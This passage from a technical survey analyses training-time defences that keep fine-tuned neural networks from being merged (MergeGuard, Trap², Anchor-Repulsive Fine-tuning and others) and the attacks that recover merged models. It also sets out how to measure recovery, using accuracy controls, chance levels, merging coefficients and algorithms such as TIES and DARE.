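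The condition is stricter than it looks, because it compares the movement of the whole layer with the gap between just two neurons. If all the neurons have the same length $w$, the norm of $W_{pre}$ is $\sqrt{3072}\,w \approx 55w$. When the norm of $\tau$ is 1% of that, or about $0.55w$, the condition fails if any two of the 3,072 neurons have a cosine similarity above about 0.7. When it is 0.1%, the condition holds unless two neurons are almost parallel. One can't be sure which case applies without a measurement.

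The attack can still succeed when the condition fails. Matching also succeeds if each fine-tuned neuron is closer to its own pretrained version than to any other, which is guaranteed if no neuron moves more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. When all 3,072 neurons move equally far, this limit is about 39 times the distance the theorem allows each neuron to move.

### From distance to cosine

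The proof uses Euclidean distance, but AGA matches neurons by cosine similarity. Guo and colleagues connect the two by noting that they agree for normalised vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle u,v\rangle ,$$

so the assignment with the smallest total squared distance is also the one with the highest total cosine similarity. But the theorem defines $\tau$ and $\delta_{min}$ with the original weights, which are not normalised.

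The three-neuron block from the section on weight matching shows the difference between matching by distance and matching by cosine. AGA uses only the incoming weights, which are 4, 2 and 1 in the anchor. The two closest are 1 apart, so the margin is $\sqrt2$. Without fine-tuning, $\tau = 0$, so the theorem's condition holds and matching by distance recovers any shuffle. But all three weights are positive, so every pair of neurons has a cosine similarity of 1, and matching by cosine could return any of the six orderings.

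One can easily repair the gap by scaling every row of $W_{pre}$ and $W_{ft}$ to length 1 and defining the task vector and the margin from those scaled matrices. The same proof then works for cosine matching. Real neurons have hundreds of incoming weights and are very unlikely to be exactly parallel, so the repaired condition may well hold. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured a wide separation between a column's own pretrained version and the next closest one, which also suggests that the condition holds. However, their figure is an average from other models, and the theorem depends on the closest pair.

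Standalone accuracy doesn't show whether the matching is correct, because AGA reorders the second layer to agree with the first, so the block computes the same function even when the matching is wrong. The high merged accuracies suggest that AGA misplaces few neurons. Researchers who apply PaRaMS to their own models know the true order, so they can count the neurons that AGA puts back correctly, as Wang, Dong and colleagues did for ArrowMatch.

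## November 2025 to 2026: defences built in during training

The Anchor-Guided Attack (AGA) succeeds because PaRaMS and MergeLock only disguise a model that would otherwise merge well. Three newer defences, MergeGuard, Trap² and Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF), change what the model learns during fine-tuning. If the weights merge badly even without a disguise, an attacker has no secret matrix to remove. These defences require extra training and slightly change the model's accuracy, and the owner can't protect a finished model without training it again.

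### MergeGuard: spreading a skill and deleting part of it

Chen and colleagues released MergeGuard in November 2025 and presented it at the CVPR conference in 2026. The owner begins by adding a penalty on large weights to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \alpha\sum_{\ell}\|\theta^{(\ell)}\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. A squared penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones. If two weights have to add up to 2, the pair $(2,0)$ costs 4 but $(1,1)$ costs only 2. Chen and colleagues expect the penalty to spread the task's information across the network. They stress that it regularises each layer independently, but every layer has the same $\alpha$, so the sum is just the squared norm of all the weights. This is the standard L2 penalty.

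The next stage, adversarial weight negation, needs no training. The owner masks one layer at a time, measures how much accuracy falls, and exempts the most important 10% of layers. In the other layers, the owner selects the most significant 10% of the weights and changes them by

$$\hat\theta = \theta' - \beta\,M\odot(\theta' - \theta_{pre}) .$$

Here $\theta'$ are the weights after the first stage, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $M$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call $\beta$ a small perturbation factor, but they set it to 1 in every experiment, which returns the selected weights exactly to their pretrained values. The stage therefore removes the fine-tuning changes from about 9% of the weights but does not reverse the direction of those changes.

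Chen and colleagues argue that deleting a few entries ruins a merge because it turns the task vector away from those of other models. They argue that the damage grows with $1-\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between two task vectors. But Ilharco and colleagues had already found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so $1-\cos\phi$ is already about 1 for unprotected models, and deleting a few entries hardly changes it.

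A simpler explanation may be that the L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the anchor. If training shrinks the weights by a fraction $c$, the task vector contains the term $-c\,\theta_{pre}$, and adding that vector to a merge shrinks the weights that all the other models depend on. Unlike the protected model, the merged model has not been trained to work with smaller weights.

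### MergeGuard's results and adaptive attacks

On ViT-L/14 with task arithmetic, MergeGuard lowered the average merged accuracy on eight image tasks from 84.47% to 40.26%. The average was 59.9% with the penalty alone and 73.6% with the deletion alone. The penalty alone reduced accuracy to about 12% on traffic signs (GTSRB) and 13% on handwritten digits (MNIST). Protection was weaker in some other settings. When Chen and colleagues merged by plain averaging, accuracy on cars fell only from 81.6% to 76.6%.

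They also tested three language models with seven to nine billion weights. When they merged Mistral-7B by task arithmetic, its score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K dropped from 75.7% to zero.

According to the abstract, the loss of standalone accuracy is below 1.5%. But the average loss on the image tasks was about 1.8 percentage points, and the models for cars and satellite images each lost more than four points. Masking the layers of ViT-L/14 one by one took between 52 minutes and 9.3 hours, depending on the dataset, whereas PaRaMS takes 173 seconds for the same architecture.

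Chen and colleagues conclude that MergeGuard beats PaRaMS. They measured an average merged accuracy of 63.4% for PaRaMS. On the same architecture and tasks, Guo and colleagues measured 6.05% for PaRaMS and 43.41% for MergeGuard. The two groups' results for MergeGuard roughly agree, so Chen and colleagues probably tested an unusually weak version of PaRaMS.

They also tried two adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In the one called Unmask, the attacker merges the models and then subtracts the protected weights, multiplied by 0.3. If the attacker used the same factor $\lambda$ for merging, the result for two models is

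$$\theta_{pre} + \lambda(\hat\tau_A + \tau_B) - \lambda(\theta_{pre} + \hat\tau_A) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{pre} + \lambda\tau_B .$$

The protected task vector $\hat\tau_A$ has disappeared, so this attack could not have recovered the protected skill. The attack's average accuracy was 64.64%, almost the same as the pretrained model's 65.12%.

The other attack, GradErase, retrains the model on a small amount of data and removes from each gradient the component along an estimate of the owner's perturbation. It reached 51.77%, but it needs data and training, which the attackers in this threat model lack. Chen and colleagues write that under both attacks MergeGuard keeps accuracy at least 20% below the unprotected level on every task, but in their own results the gap on the scene dataset SUN397 is only about six points under either attack.

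AGA was a better test, even though MergeGuard has no secret matrix for it to find. On ViT-B/32, it raised average protected-task accuracy from 33.97% to 50.56%, compared with 67.23% without protection. The shrinking probably explains this, because AGA's regression removes any uniform shrinking of an attention matrix along with the disguise, as the section on the recovery theorems showed.

The recovery was uneven. Accuracy on RESISC45 (aerial scenes), EuroSAT (satellite images) and DTD (textures) returned to within one point of the unprotected level, but accuracy on MNIST reached only 49.04%, compared with 97.55% unprotected. AGA can't restore the fine-tuning that MergeGuard deleted, and it doesn't correct shrinking in the feed-forward blocks. An attacker could also estimate that shrinking by comparing each layer with the anchor, but Guo and colleagues did not try this.

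### Trap²: an update that works at only one scale

Jang and colleagues start from the fact that merging usually rescales a task vector. Averaging $N$ models, for instance, multiplies each one by $1/N$. Their defence, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains a task vector $\tau$ to work at scale 1 and fail at other scales. It minimises

$$J(\tau) = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{pre}+\tau) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\tfrac{1}{s}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{pre}+s\tau)\right].$$

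The first term is the ordinary training loss. Subtracting the second rewards the model for a high loss when someone rescales its task vector. At each training step, the owner draws one scale $s$ at random, between 0.05 and 0.95 or between 1.05 and 2. The factor $1/s$ strengthens the training signal at small scales, where gradients are weak. For the image adapters, $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 0.001, and the owner must choose it separately for each dataset. It must be small because the loss has no upper limit, so a large $\gamma$ could make damage at the wrong scales outweigh performance at the right one.

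A one-dimensional attention head shows how such an update can exist. Suppose the query and key weights are both 1 in the anchor, and the update adds 9 to the query weight and subtracts 0.9 from the key weight. At full scale the weights are 10 and 0.1, so the two changes offset each other and the product is still 1. At half scale the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and the product is about 3. Training can find less obvious combinations of this kind across many layers, and they need not involve attention.

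This allows Trap² to protect LoRA adapters, which MergeGuard's threat model excludes. An owner who publishes only an adapter can't protect it with MergeLock, because users add the adapter to pretrained weights that the owner has not transformed, so the inserted matrices don't cancel. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock's matrices to adapters for ViT-B/32, average standalone accuracy fell from 88.1% to 6.3%. PaRaMS kept the adapters working but barely affected merging. However, they drew its scale factors from 0.5 to 1.5, a range too narrow to disrupt merging much.

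For the main tests, Jang and colleagues protected one of eight image models, merged it with the other seven and averaged accuracy over all eight tasks. They repeated this for each model in turn. These are the results for task arithmetic:

| Model and release | Pretrained | Alone, unprotected | Alone, Trap² | Merged, unprotected | Merged, Trap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, adapters | 42.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
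| ViT-L/14, adapters | 60.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt, adapters | 54.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32, full weights | 42.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 50.0% | 28.5% |

ConvNeXt is an image network without attention, so defences like MergeLock don't apply to it. Standalone accuracy barely fell in any setting, and rose on ViT-L/14. Each training step took 1.72 times as long as usual, though on five of the eight datasets the protected adapter reached the same target accuracy sooner than the unprotected one.

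The unprotected merges in this table are poor, so there was little merged skill to protect. Those made from adapters beat the pretrained ViT models by only two to six points, and the ConvNeXt merge was worse than the pretrained model. TSV, a stronger merging method that makes the main directions of the different updates perpendicular before combining them, gives better evidence. In TSV's best setting on ViT-L/14, the unprotected merge reached 74.6%, while the merge with a Trap² adapter reached 39.4%.

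Jang and colleagues also protected Llama-3.1-8B adapters for two sets of mathematical word problems. A model merged by averaging two unprotected adapters correctly answered a question about how much a woman earns from selling duck eggs. When either adapter was protected with Trap², the merged model repeated the same few symbols.

### Can an attacker keep the right scale?

Jang and colleagues helped the merger by trying several scaling coefficients, always including 1, and keeping the one that worked best on validation data. In task arithmetic, however, all eight updates shared the same coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, the protected update has its intended scale, but the seven others are also added at full strength and interfere with it.

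An attacker who knows about Trap² could treat the updates differently:

$$\theta_m = \theta_{pre} + \tau_A^p + \lambda_B\tau_B ,$$

with the protected task vector $\tau_A^p$ at full scale and a small $\lambda_B$ for the attacker's own model. This needs no data for the protected task. It might fail, because nothing in the training guarantees that $\tau_A^p$ tolerates other changes to the weights, but it is the obvious adaptive attack and none of the task-arithmetic tests covers it.

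Jang and colleagues also tested attackers who had data. RegMean, which chooses the merged weights by regression on activations, scored 49.1% without a protected ViT-B/32 adapter and 9.5% with one. ProDistill uses 64 examples per task to learn a separate coefficient for every weight, so it could in principle have kept the protected update at full scale, but its average fell from 73.8% to 49.2%.

The results behind that average varied widely with which adapter was protected. ProDistill still reached 70.7%, close to the unprotected result, when it was the texture adapter, but only 20.4% when it was the traffic-sign adapter. An attacker with a few examples can therefore largely defeat Trap² in some cases.

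Neither Jang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report testing AGA against Trap². If training mostly produced compensating changes between query and key, as in the one-dimensional example, AGA's regression might undo them. It would not undo a sensitivity to scale that arises elsewhere in the network. The published results don't show which of these effects training mainly produces.

### Pushing attention away from the anchor

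Guo and colleagues proposed ARF in the paper that introduced AGA. They attribute the attack's success to how little fine-tuning changes the weights, so they train the attention weights to move further. The training loss in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda_{dist}\sum_{\theta}\min\big(0,\ \rho\|\theta_{pre}\| - \|\theta-\theta_{pre}\|\big),$$

where the sum runs over the query, key, value and output matrices, $\lambda_{dist} = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$. According to the text, this pushes each matrix away from the anchor until the distance reaches 5% of the anchor's norm, and then stops.

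The printed formula does the opposite. Suppose the anchor's norm is 100, so the margin is 5. At a distance of 1, the term is $\min(0,4)=0$ and there is no push. At a distance of 6, it is $\min(0,-1)=-1$, and moving further away lowers the loss without limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stops well short of 5% of the anchor's norm, so the term would normally never act. Replacing $\min$ with $\max$ gives the behaviour that Guo and colleagues describe, with a penalty of 4 at a distance of 1 and none beyond 5. The $\min$ is probably a misprint, since the term clearly affected their results.

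With the corrected formula, the push always points along the displacement that training has already produced. Meanwhile, the task loss steers the weights towards directions that do the model little harm. After training, the owner also multiplies the attention weights by secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. All the results for ARF include both steps. These are the averages on ViT-B/32, with the merged columns giving protected-task accuracy under task arithmetic:

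| Defence | Standalone | Merged | Merged after AGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.81% | 67.23% | – |
| MergeLock | unchanged by design | 5.10% | 66.39% |
| MergeGuard | 86.31% | 33.97% | 50.56% |
| ARF | 88.11% | 4.63% | 27.42% |

AGA's recovery fraction is 36% against ARF, 50% against MergeGuard and nearly 99% against MergeLock. ARF also resisted the attack on ViT-L/14, where AGA raised merged accuracy from 4.53% to 29.26%, compared with 84.58% without protection. With two newer merging methods on ViT-B/32, accuracy after the attack was 28.17% and 34.28%. ARF is the only tested defence that gives strong protection before AGA and substantial protection after it.

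### Why would a 5% margin be enough?

At the 5% margin, the anchor is still twenty times as large as the task vector, so by Guo and colleagues' account of AGA, the attack should still find the secret matrix. That matrix cancels from the recovered weights, so AGA would return the same weights if the owner had not used the matrix. The matrix helps against people who merge without attacking, but the protection that remains after AGA must come from the repulsion.

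Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights by about 0.1% to 1% of the anchor's norm, and ARF moves them 5 to 50 times as far. The bound on averaging damage from the background section grows with the square of the distance, so it becomes 25 to 2,500 times as large. ARF's displacement may therefore be too large for merging even though it is tiny next to the anchor, and even if the attacker recovers every weight perfectly.

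Alternatively, AGA itself may do the damage, because the part of the task vector that it loses grows in proportion to the vector's size. In generic position, the error would be about 1.4% of the weights' norm, compared with at most 0.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fitting the query and key separately could add to the harm.

Two simple experiments could distinguish these explanations. Merging a repelled model that has no secret matrix would show the damage from distance alone. Testing the recovered model by itself would show how much damage AGA does. Guo and colleagues report neither for ARF.

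The paper's sensitivity test makes the role of distance less clear. Raising $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.08 should have quadrupled the distance the weights moved, but it lowered accuracy after the attack only from 28.75% to 26.36%. Either almost all the damage occurs before the weights have moved by 2%, or the margin does not control the distance as intended. The paper doesn't report how far the weights actually moved.

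Guo and colleagues also did not test any attack designed against ARF. AGA was developed for models with small task vectors, and ARF was designed to stop AGA, so this result is weak evidence of how ARF would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could fit the query and key weights as a pair, as described in the section on the recovery theorems, and fit the value and output weights in a similar way. This would bring the attention weights close to the anchor without changing what the protected model computes, which would rule out one of the two sources of damage.

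Resetting the attention weights to the anchor would be even simpler, since ARF leaves the feed-forward blocks undisguised. The attacker would lose the fine-tuning in attention, and the remaining fine-tuning might not work well without it. But the merged models that AGA recovered from ARF averaged only 25.9% accuracy on seven of the tasks. Jang and colleagues measured an average of 45.8% on the same seven for the pretrained ViT-B/32 with no fine-tuning, although the two papers may have used different test splits. The weights that AGA recovers seem to lower accuracy, so an attacker might gain accuracy by discarding them.

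### Work since July 2026

No defence that blocks merging appears to have been published between July and early December 2026. The closest later work helps owners trace merged models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a way to train a watermark into a language model's weights so that it survives merging. During training, the method repeatedly simulates merging the watermarked model with its unwatermarked base, which is usually the hardest merge for the watermark to survive.

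Averaging a model with its base gives $\theta_{pre}+s\tau$, the same rescaling that Trap² simulates. Trap² trains the model to fail under this rescaling, whereas the watermarking method trains the watermark to remain detectable. The watermark doesn't prevent merging, but it also doesn't require making the weights fragile.

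## How to judge whether recovery has succeeded

An attack can look complete by one measure and partial by another. Against MergeBarrier on ViT-B/32, Guo and colleagues' Anchor-Guided Attack (AGA) recovers 83% of the accuracy lost on the protected task, but 99% of the loss in average accuracy across all eight merged tasks. Researchers also measure standalone accuracy, distance to the anchor, the loss along the line between two models, and the similarity of their internal features.

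### What accuracy can miss

Accuracy on the protected task is the most direct measure of whether the attacker has obtained the owner's skill, but it ignores the other tasks. An attacker who used the protected model alone would keep its full accuracy on that task without merging anything.

The average over all merged tasks has the opposite weakness, because with eight tasks the protected one counts for only an eighth. If accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits fell from 97.55% to the 10% expected from guessing, the average would drop by just 11 points, and gains on other tasks could hide part of that. Guo and colleagues cite the average for MergeLock, 0.06 points below the unprotected figure, as evidence of a high-fidelity reconstruction. But the shortfall on the protected task is 0.84 points, which lowers the average by only about 0.1.

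Standalone accuracy reveals whether an attack has damaged the model, but a MergeLock model passes this test before anyone attacks it.

### What loss and feature similarity can miss

The loss along the line between two models directly tests the basin explanation, but many merges don't lie on that line. On the line, the two task vectors' coefficients add up to 1. In task arithmetic, the coefficients add up to 1.6 for two models with $\lambda = 0.8$, and to 2.4 for eight models with the usual $\lambda = 0.3$. A low barrier between two models is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee a good merge.

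Wei and colleagues also compared features, the values that each layer outputs. Write $f^{(\ell)}(x;\theta)$ for the output of layer $\ell$ and $\theta_m$ for the merge at $\lambda = 0.5$. The layer-wise similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}^{(\ell)} = \cos\Big(f^{(\ell)}(x;\theta_m),\; \tfrac12 f^{(\ell)}(x;\theta_A) + \tfrac12 f^{(\ell)}(x;\theta_B)\Big).$$

A cosine similarity near 1 means that averaging the weights has almost the same effect as averaging the features. On ViT-L/14, the similarity was much lower when one of the two models carried PaRaMS. PaRaMS does not change the output of any complete attention or feed-forward block, so the averaged features are the same with and without protection, which makes the comparison fair. The measure can also show in which layers a merge goes wrong. However, high similarity does not guarantee high accuracy, because cosine similarity ignores the length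 of the feature vectors and an average of two models' features may suit neither task.

### A large distance does not make recovery hard

All these measures require test inputs, and most require labels too. An attacker with no data can compute only distances between weights. Wang and colleagues treat distance as a sign of security and argue that MergeLock resists alignment because its weights remain far from the anchor afterwards.

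How far a protection moves the weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. Suppose the owner multiplies a head's query weights $W$ by 1,000 and divides its key weights by 1,000. The query weights move by $999\,\|W\|$, but the attacker can undo the change by estimating one number. Apart from rounding errors, the size of the displacement doesn't affect recovery, which depends on whether the attacker's search includes the inverse and whether the anchor contains enough information to identify it.

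In the published results, moving weights further from the anchor does not necessarily make a defence more resistant to AGA. MergeLock moved the query and key weights of a scene-recognition model 13 times as far from the anchor as PaRaMS did, yet models protected by either defence reach the same average merged accuracy after AGA. Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF) aims to move the attention weights by only 5% of the anchor's norm before it adds a secret matrix, and it withstands AGA better than both.

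Distance from the anchor is more useful for detecting failure, as in the rotation attack on MergeLock. A small distance is weaker evidence of success, because the anchor itself is at distance zero and contains none of the fine-tuning. Researchers who protect their own models have the original fine-tuned weights, so they can measure the remaining error directly. Dividing that error by the length of the task vector gives $\|W^a - W_{ft}\| / \|\tau\|$, which equals 1 for the anchor.

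### Recovery fractions side by side

The recovery fraction puts the published results on a common scale. All these results are for ViT-B/32 with task arithmetic:

| Protection and attack | What the accuracy covers | Unprotected | Protected | Attacked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS, its developers' attack | SVHN model merged with six others | 84.13% | 7.12% | 80.32% | 95% |
| PaRaMS with 10% zeros, same attack | SVHN model merged with six others | 84.13% | 7.01% | 64.35% | 74% |
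| MergeLock, rotations | SUN397 model in seven pairs | 78.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 2% |
| MergeLock, rotations | MNIST model in seven pairs | 90.8% | 7.1% | 22.5% | 18% |
| MergeLock, AGA | Protected task, eight models merged | 67.23% | 5.10% | 66.39% | 99% |
| MergeBarrier, AGA | Protected task, eight models merged | 67.23% | 29.32% | 60.80% | 83% |
| MergeBarrier, AGA | All tasks, eight models merged | 67.23% | 37.45% | 66.83% | 99% |
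| ARF, AGA | Protected task, eight models merged | 67.23% | 4.63% | 27.42% | 36% |

The rows come from three papers with different protocols, so small differences between them mean little. Accuracy depends heavily on how many models are merged. When Wei and colleagues merged unprotected ViT-B/32 models, average accuracy fell from around 85% with two models to 63% with seven. For the MergeLock pairs, accuracy also appears to be averaged over both tasks. Such differences could explain a gap between 95% and 99%, but they are far too small to explain the gap between 2% and 99% for MergeLock.

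### Chance level, and leaving the protected model out

Differences in accuracy below the level of random guessing have no meaning. The eight image tasks have between 10 and 397 classes, and uniform guessing would average 4.7% accuracy across them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, PaRaMS, MergeLock and ARF all brought merged accuracy to within a point of that level before any attack, so their ranking is unimportant. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present 0.3% for MergeLock as better than 1.4% for PaRaMS when merging models for scenes and cars, although neither merged model would be of any use.

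Recovery needs a stronger control than chance level, because the attacker can always leave the protected model out of the merge. In task arithmetic, this is the same as replacing the protected weights with the pretrained ones, which sets their task vector to zero. The recovered weights are useful only if they perform better than this substitution. AGA's error bound alone does not guarantee that, because an attack that returns the anchor could still satisfy the bound.

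Guo and colleagues do not report such a merge. The accuracy of the pretrained ViT-B/32 model by itself, which Jang and colleagues measured on seven of the same datasets, is a rough substitute:

| Task | Pretrained model alone | Unprotected merge | MergeLock after AGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 59.4% | 55.52% | 55.17% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 60.3% | 60.24% | 59.94% |
| Textures (DTD) | 44.1% | 47.02% | 46.44% |
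| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 45.5% | 69.32% | 68.40% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32.3% | 63.20% | 61.45% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 31.4% | 83.25% | 81.15% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.0% | 97.55% | 97.06% |

On cars and aerial scenes, even the unprotected merge is no better than the pretrained model, so a high score after the attack doesn't show whether the attacker recovered any fine-tuning. The last four tasks are a real test of recovery, and AGA does very well on them.

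If pretrained accuracy counts as zero recovery, MergeLock's recovery fraction over these seven tasks falls slightly, to 96%, but MergeBarrier's falls to 69%. ARF's becomes negative because the attacked merge does worse than the pretrained model, so by this standard the 36% in the first table is not even a partial success for the attacker. These figures are approximate because the other seven models in a merge also affect accuracy on the protected task, and because the two papers' tests clearly differ. A model fine-tuned on cars scored 99.5% in one and 76.4% in the other.

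The same control changes how to interpret the results for the MergeLock pairs. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the seven partner tasks have an average standalone accuracy of about 91%. If an attacker dropped the SUN397 model and kept only the partner, the average over both tasks would therefore be at least 45%, even if the partner recognised no scenes. The merges after the rotation attack averaged 5.4%.

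Wei and colleagues did report a control of this kind when they merged image generators based on Stable Diffusion. They scored each model by how closely its images matched the prompt. For one prompt, the unprotected merge scored 0.342, the merge with PaRaMS scored 0.128, and the attacker's own unmerged model scored 0.325. An attack that only raised the protected merge's score to 0.325 would have a recovery fraction of 92%, but the result would be no better than the model the attacker already had.

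### Merging coefficients

A merge can fail because $\lambda$ was badly chosen, so a test at only one value can make an unprotected model look protected. Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for pairs that included the SUN397 model. Without protection, accuracy varied by nearly five points and was highest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.6. With MergeLock, it stayed between about 2% and 5%. Wei and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.8 for a satellite-image model paired with each of six others. Accuracy stayed above 60% without protection and below 25% with PaRaMS.

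Both sweeps show that the defence's success doesn't depend on a favourable choice of $\lambda$, but they don't cover recovered models, whose best coefficient may be different. A thorough sweep would also give the protected model its own coefficient, which matters most for Trap². If the sweep includes zero, it also covers leaving that model out of the merge.

An attacker without data can't run such a sweep, so a test of a data-free attack should report accuracy at a commonly used value as well as at the best one.

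### TIES, DARE and AdaMerging

A defence that ruins task arithmetic may be weaker against other merging algorithms, so most of the papers test several.

TIES-Merging is designed to keep task vectors from cancelling one another. It trims each task vector to its largest entries, adds up the remaining changes to each weight, and merges only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose three models change a weight by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.01, and trimming removes the last change. The other two add up to 0.2, so TIES keeps 0.5 and discards −0.3. A MergeLock model's displacement is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary task vector, so it would probably determine the sign for almost every weight, and the merged model would take on its disguised weights.

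DARE (drop and rescale) prepares task vectors for merging by another algorithm. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by $1-p$, which leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged. With $p = 0.9$, about one entry in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. The zeros make it less likely that two models change the same weight.

AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer of each model. It needs unlabelled test images, so it is not data-free. It adjusts the coefficients until the merged model's predictions on those images have low entropy, meaning the model is confident, but confident predictions can still be wrong. In principle it could have kept the partner's skill by giving the MergeLock model coefficients near zero, but its merges averaged only 5.6%.

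The choice of algorithm can change a defence's measured strength several times over. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2-13B, these are the average merged scores for each method:

| Merging method | Unprotected | MergeBarrier |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 41.1 | 0.9 |
| TIES | 39.7 | 4.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 5.9 |
| DARE with TIES | 39.2 | 8.7 |

The unprotected scores barely differ across rows, but the protected score is about nine times as high in the last row as in the first. MergeBarrier still provides strong protection in every row, though testing with task arithmetic alone would have made it look almost perfect.

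Methods with random steps also need repeated runs. Li and colleagues merged three models using DARE and task arithmetic. After PaRaMS was decoded, the mathematics score was 60.07 and the instruction score was 29.99, compared with 51.82 and 35.83 without protection. Decoding can't plausibly improve a model's mathematics by eight points, so differences of that size in a single setting are probably noise.

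### An attack as broad as the defence

A failed attack is informative only if its search included the exact inverse of the secret transformation. The rotation attack on MergeLock did not include that inverse in its search.

Before testing a defence, researchers can apply the exact inverse of its secret transformation, which they know, and confirm that the merge recovers fully. They can then check whether the attack's search could have produced that inverse. If it couldn't, a low recovery fraction measures the limits of the attack. Each new defence should also be tested with an attack designed against it, rather than with the few obvious inversions that Zhou and colleagues criticised.

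### How strong is MergeBarrier?

The starting point of the recovery fraction, accuracy under protection, can also vary widely between papers. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested MergeBarrier on models for instructions, mathematics and programming, which they merged by task arithmetic. The figures are scores without protection and with it, before any attempt to undo the attention flips:

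| Benchmark | LLaMA-2-13B (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2-7B (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.81 → 3.11 | 29.04 → 14.51 |
| GSM8K | 59.82 → 5.11 | 66.79 → 19.71 |
| MBPP | 33.80 → 0.00 | 51.48 → 13.17 |

The LLaMA merge kept 7% of its unprotected average, and the Qwen merge kept 32%. Results also vary within Guo and colleagues' paper. MergeBarrier left 44% of the unprotected accuracy on ViT-B/32 but only 8% on the larger ViT-L/14. On ViT-B/32, a protected MNIST model had an accuracy of 70.59% with task arithmetic, 80.25% with CAT Merging and 10.20% with LOT Merging.

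Such differences could come from how many attention directions the owner flips, from $\lambda$, which affects how much damage each flip does, or from differences between the base models. Without knowing which matters most, one can't assign MergeBarrier a single strength, and a weak result may come from weak settings.

The conflicting measurements of PaRaMS on ViT-L/14, described in the previous section, are a more extreme case of the same problem. Anyone who uses a rival defence as a baseline should first reproduce its published results.

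### What the attacker knows and has

Some papers assume an attacker who has read about the defence, and others assume one who has not. This assumption can change the result greatly. For PaRaMS, Wei and colleagues report about 7% for the uninformed attacker and 80% for the informed one. A defender who reports only the uninformed result has not shown that the defence works against attackers who know about it.

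Access to data changes the problem more than knowledge does. Li and colleagues let an attacker fine-tune the merged model on a limited set of labelled examples. As the number of examples grew, a merge with a MergeBarrier model improved only slightly, while a merge with a TaylorMLP model improved a lot. They do not report how much compute the fine-tuning used. Their attacker also fine-tuned the ruined merge directly, whereas a better-prepared attacker would first undo the attention flips using only the weights. The test also needs a control in which the attacker uses the same examples to fine-tune a merge that excludes the protected model, because some of the improvement may come from the labels.

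Distillation does not require the secret. Wei and colleagues used the protected SVHN model to label images from the same distribution as its training data, then fine-tuned the pretrained model on those labels. Merging this copy gave 82.27%, compared with 84.13% for the unprotected original. The recovery fraction was 98% against the version of PaRaMS with random zeros, where their weight-only attack had reached only 74%.

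The cost is much higher than for an attack on the weights. These are average times over seven datasets on one workstation with a professional graphics card:

| Step | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by task arithmetic | 1.59 seconds | 5.08 seconds |
| Applying PaRaMS | 57 seconds | 173 seconds |
| Fine-tuning from the pretrained model | 2.57 hours | 7.83 hours |
| Distillation | 3.82 hours | 11.42 hours |

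Wei and colleagues dismiss distillation because it takes about one and a half times as long as fine-tuning. Their argument holds for an attacker who already has labelled data. An attacker with only unlabelled images would have to pay people to label them before fine-tuning in the ordinary way, but the protected model can provide labels for free. For that attacker, four hours of distillation on one graphics card may be worthwhile.
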